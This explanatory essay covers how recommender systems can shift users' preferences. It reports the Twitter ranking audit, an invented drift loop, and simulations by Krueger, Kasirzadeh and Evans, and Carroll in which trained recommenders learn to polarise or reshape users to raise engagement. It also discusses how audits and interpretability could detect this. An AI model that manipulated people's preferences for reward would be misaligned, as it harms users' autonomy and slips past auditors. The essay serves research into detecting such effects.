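Engagement data do not record whether people were glad to have seen a post, so no interpretability method can recover this from a model trained only on such data. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked people directly. They recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

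The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much answers varied in the chronological feed).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
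| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry. The tweets made people slightly happier, by 0.12, but also angrier, by 0.27. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore met its target while showing users political tweets they wanted less than those in the chronological feed.

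The large weight that Twitter gave to replies in 2023 is a possible cause. Twitter could have tested this by lowering the weight for some users.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about 20 tweets per person by whether that person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So what users say they want is an imperfect target too. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, hostile tweets became much rarer, and people did not see more tweets from their own side. A platform would have far more tweets to choose from, so its results might differ.

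The audit compared the two feeds at one moment. Twitter's ranking could already have influenced whom people followed and what authors wrote, and both affect the chronological feed. The comparison would miss any such effect that the feeds shared.

### A readable rule that leads to drift

The following loop is an invented illustration and does not describe any real platform. A service offers documentaries and comedies. Let p be a user's taste for documentaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of documentaries that the service shows is

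s = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

Squaring gives an advantage to whichever kind the user prefers. After each round, the user's taste moves a fifth of the way towards what the service has shown:

p ← p + 0.2 × (s − p)

| Rounds completed | Taste for documentaries | Share shown next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.560 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.571 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.585 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.750 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.957 | 99.8% |

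The service's rule is readable and never changes. In the first round it looks harmless, because someone who slightly prefers documentaries gets slightly more of them. An auditor who reads only this rule cannot see the drift, because the drift also depends on how the user's taste responds to recommendations, which the second formula describes. If the user's taste did not respond, the same rule would keep showing 60% documentaries.

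With both formulas, an engineer could predict the drift on paper. When tastes are almost balanced, the distance from 0.5 grows by about 20% each round. Someone who starts at exactly 0.5 stays there, and someone who starts at 0.45 drifts towards comedies. Showing documentaries in direct proportion to taste, so that s = p, would stop the drift. But a real service has to use logs or experiments to estimate the formula for how its users respond.

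*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) also treats a user's interest as something that changes from round to round, and works out the conditions under which it becomes extreme. It distinguishes a narrowing of what the system selects from a change in the user's interest, two effects that people often confuse. According to *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020), one remedy from this work is to recommend some items at random from a large pool. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that the model treats users and items as independent of each other, whereas in collaborative filtering one person's behaviour affects what others see.

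The service's estimate of a user's preferences can drift even if the user does not change. Suppose it shows 60 documentaries and 40 comedies to someone who clicks on 55% of documentaries and 45% of comedies. That person clicks on 33 documentaries and 18 comedies, so a model that counts only clicks would estimate their preference for documentaries at 65%. Dividing the clicks by the number of items shown recovers the original click rates of 55% and 45%. An auditor therefore needs logs of everything the service showed, including items nobody clicked on.

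Evidence from real platforms is mixed. The TikTok audit with copied accounts showed that a feed can quickly narrow to one topic, but it could not test whether the feed changes users' tastes, because automated accounts have none. Milli and colleagues point to YouTube studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so some of what looked like the algorithm's influence may have been the users' own choice.

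### Training that rewards changing the user

A recommender that has to predict clicks can do better by predicting more accurately or by making its users easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that an incentive to change users can have no effect because the learning algorithm ignores what happens in later rounds. They call such an incentive hidden and show that a different training procedure can cause it to affect the recommender's behaviour, even if the target stays the same.

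In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A program trained only on its immediate reward should not cooperate, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this change, many programs cooperated. Those that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefits when the procedure compared scores, so it was more likely to copy them.

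The same paper simulates a news service in which seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, so interests drift under any recommender. Users who dislike what they see visit less often. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Once accuracy passed 60%, recommenders trained this way also caused more drift than ordinary ones with the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the recommenders among separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from the changes it caused. This had worked in the simpler tests but did not work well here.

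An auditor who looked only at the finished recommenders would find the same kind of network trained for the same target. Auditors would also have to ask how the company chose between versions. Meta's automated search for good Explore settings has less control over the result than population-based training, which also copies the trained networks. But if such a search judged settings by several weeks of use, it could still favour those that change users in profitable ways.

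Reinforcement learning can train a system on its total reward over many steps, which makes the incentive to change users' preferences explicit. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define a test for whether a system acts on this incentive. They compare the trained system with one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the first system is exploiting "user tampering".

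Their simulation gives each of five users 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a left- or right-wing user more likely to click on articles from their own side, a simplified version of an effect that some studies of social media have found. The trained system spent roughly the first quarter of each session learning a user's politics. In the second quarter it recommended mostly articles from the other side, and after that mostly articles from the user's own side. It did not do this to the centrist, whose preferences it could not change.

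One of the simulated users starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. If nothing changed, thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. Suppose that showing eight right-wing articles first raised the 40% to 70% (an invented figure). This polarising strategy would get 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.7 = 16.2 clicks. In the actual simulation, a simple method that recommended at random for ten rounds and then kept to the most successful source got about as many clicks as the polarising strategy. The system still learned the polarising strategy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

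Someone who could read this system's rules would notice that it recommends right-wing articles to people who rarely click on them. But recommenders also try unlikely items to learn more about a user, and the scores alone may not show whether the system is doing that or shifting the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test that can distinguish the two, but it requires a second training run with simulated users whose preferences stay fixed. Their system makes no explicit predictions of users' future tastes. One that did would be easier to check, because an auditor could see whether it predicted that a recommendation would change those tastes.

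### Estimating preference shifts before launch

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues want companies to estimate how a recommender would change users' preferences before launching it. The company first trains a neural network to predict how people's preferences develop, using logs of what they saw and chose. It then uses the network to simulate how the same people would respond to the new recommender.

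To evaluate the result, the method scores each chosen item by the engagement it would get under three sets of preferences: the user's preferences at that moment, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if all recommendations had been random. The table gives total scores for three recommenders in a simulation where the researchers knew the users' true preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
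|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training on long-term engagement produced the highest engagement, but the recommended items had slightly negative value by the users' original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this and reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but a large platform that values gains of a fraction of a percent would not. The recommender trained on immediate engagement also shifted preferences, so avoiding long-term rewards would not fully solve the problem.

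A real company would have to estimate preferences from its logs. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the recommender with the penalty still came out ahead, but the estimates overrated the one without it, giving it a total of 8.91 across the three measures when the true total was 6.33. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. In addition, Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would benefit from changing its users.

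All of these demonstrations of preference shifts used simulated users. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes some indirect evidence from real platforms. Changes to recommenders can affect people's moods, beliefs and preferences, and companies have had to demote clickbait and angry posts. These posts may have spread because rankers learned to exploit immediate reactions, although what people want and what authors post probably played a part.

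In the experiment on X described earlier, people kept following conservative activists after the algorithmic feed was switched off. This shows that the recommender had a lasting effect, but not that it had learned to cause this effect because it increased later engagement. To establish that, researchers would need to know what the system was rewarded for in training and compare it with one trained without that reward.

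### Tracking named features across retrainings

An auditor who can read a model once can find out what it rewards and which features raise its scores. To look for a preference shift, the auditor should also ask over what period training adds up rewards and which metric the company uses to choose between models. These facts may appear in the training code or internal documents, but not in the finished model. Measures of what users can do have a similar limit. Sharma and colleagues note that most existing causal measures for recommender audits cover only one step, so they would miss a drift like the one towards documentaries.

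Companies retrain their recommenders often, so auditors could measure the same named features after each retraining and look for a trend. For a feature such as outrage, they could measure how much it adds to the scores of a fixed set of test posts for a fixed set of invented users. Because the posts and users stay the same, any change would have to come from the model. Auditors could also measure how active the feature is in the embeddings of real users.

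At Facebook, the effect on test posts would probably have jumped in January 2018, when comments became worth 30 points. In the documentary loop, it would never change, because the service uses the same rule in every round. The auditors would have to look at the users, and even then an average could mislead them. If half the users start with a taste of 0.55 and half with 0.45, the two groups reach 0.75 and 0.25 after ten rounds, but the average stays at 0.50. They would need to track how far apart users are, or follow the same people over time.

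Features may also be hard to match between versions of a model. Retraining can rotate the embeddings, and a new sparse autoencoder may split one feature into several. Engineers could instead keep a fixed set of posts that people have labelled as outrage, and train a new linear probe to recognise them after each retraining. This would make the measurements easier to compare, but it would cover only concepts that someone had thought to label. Engineers should also retrain the model several times on the same data to learn how much the measurements vary by chance.

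If outrage became more common in users' embeddings, the trend alone would not show whether the ranker or an election caused it. To test this, the company could give a small, randomly chosen group a feed with many random recommendations. If outrage rose as much in that group as among other users, the election would be the more likely cause.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested this kind of tracking on a recommender. Simulations by Krueger and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans, and Carroll and colleagues tracked users' interests and the systems' choices, not named features inside the models. Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider interpretability a promising way to find out what a system is planning, but warn that the system's internal concepts may not match human ones. A system could work towards changing someone's tastes without having any feature that a person would label as representing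 that aim.

The simulated news service would be a good place for a first test, because researchers can measure exactly how far its users' interests have moved. They could train recommenders with and without population-based training, extract features after each retraining and see how soon the features reveal the extra drift. They should also check how soon the drift appears in logs of what users were shown and clicked on. If the logs reveal it just as early, a company would not need readable features to detect the drift, though the features might still help engineers find its cause.
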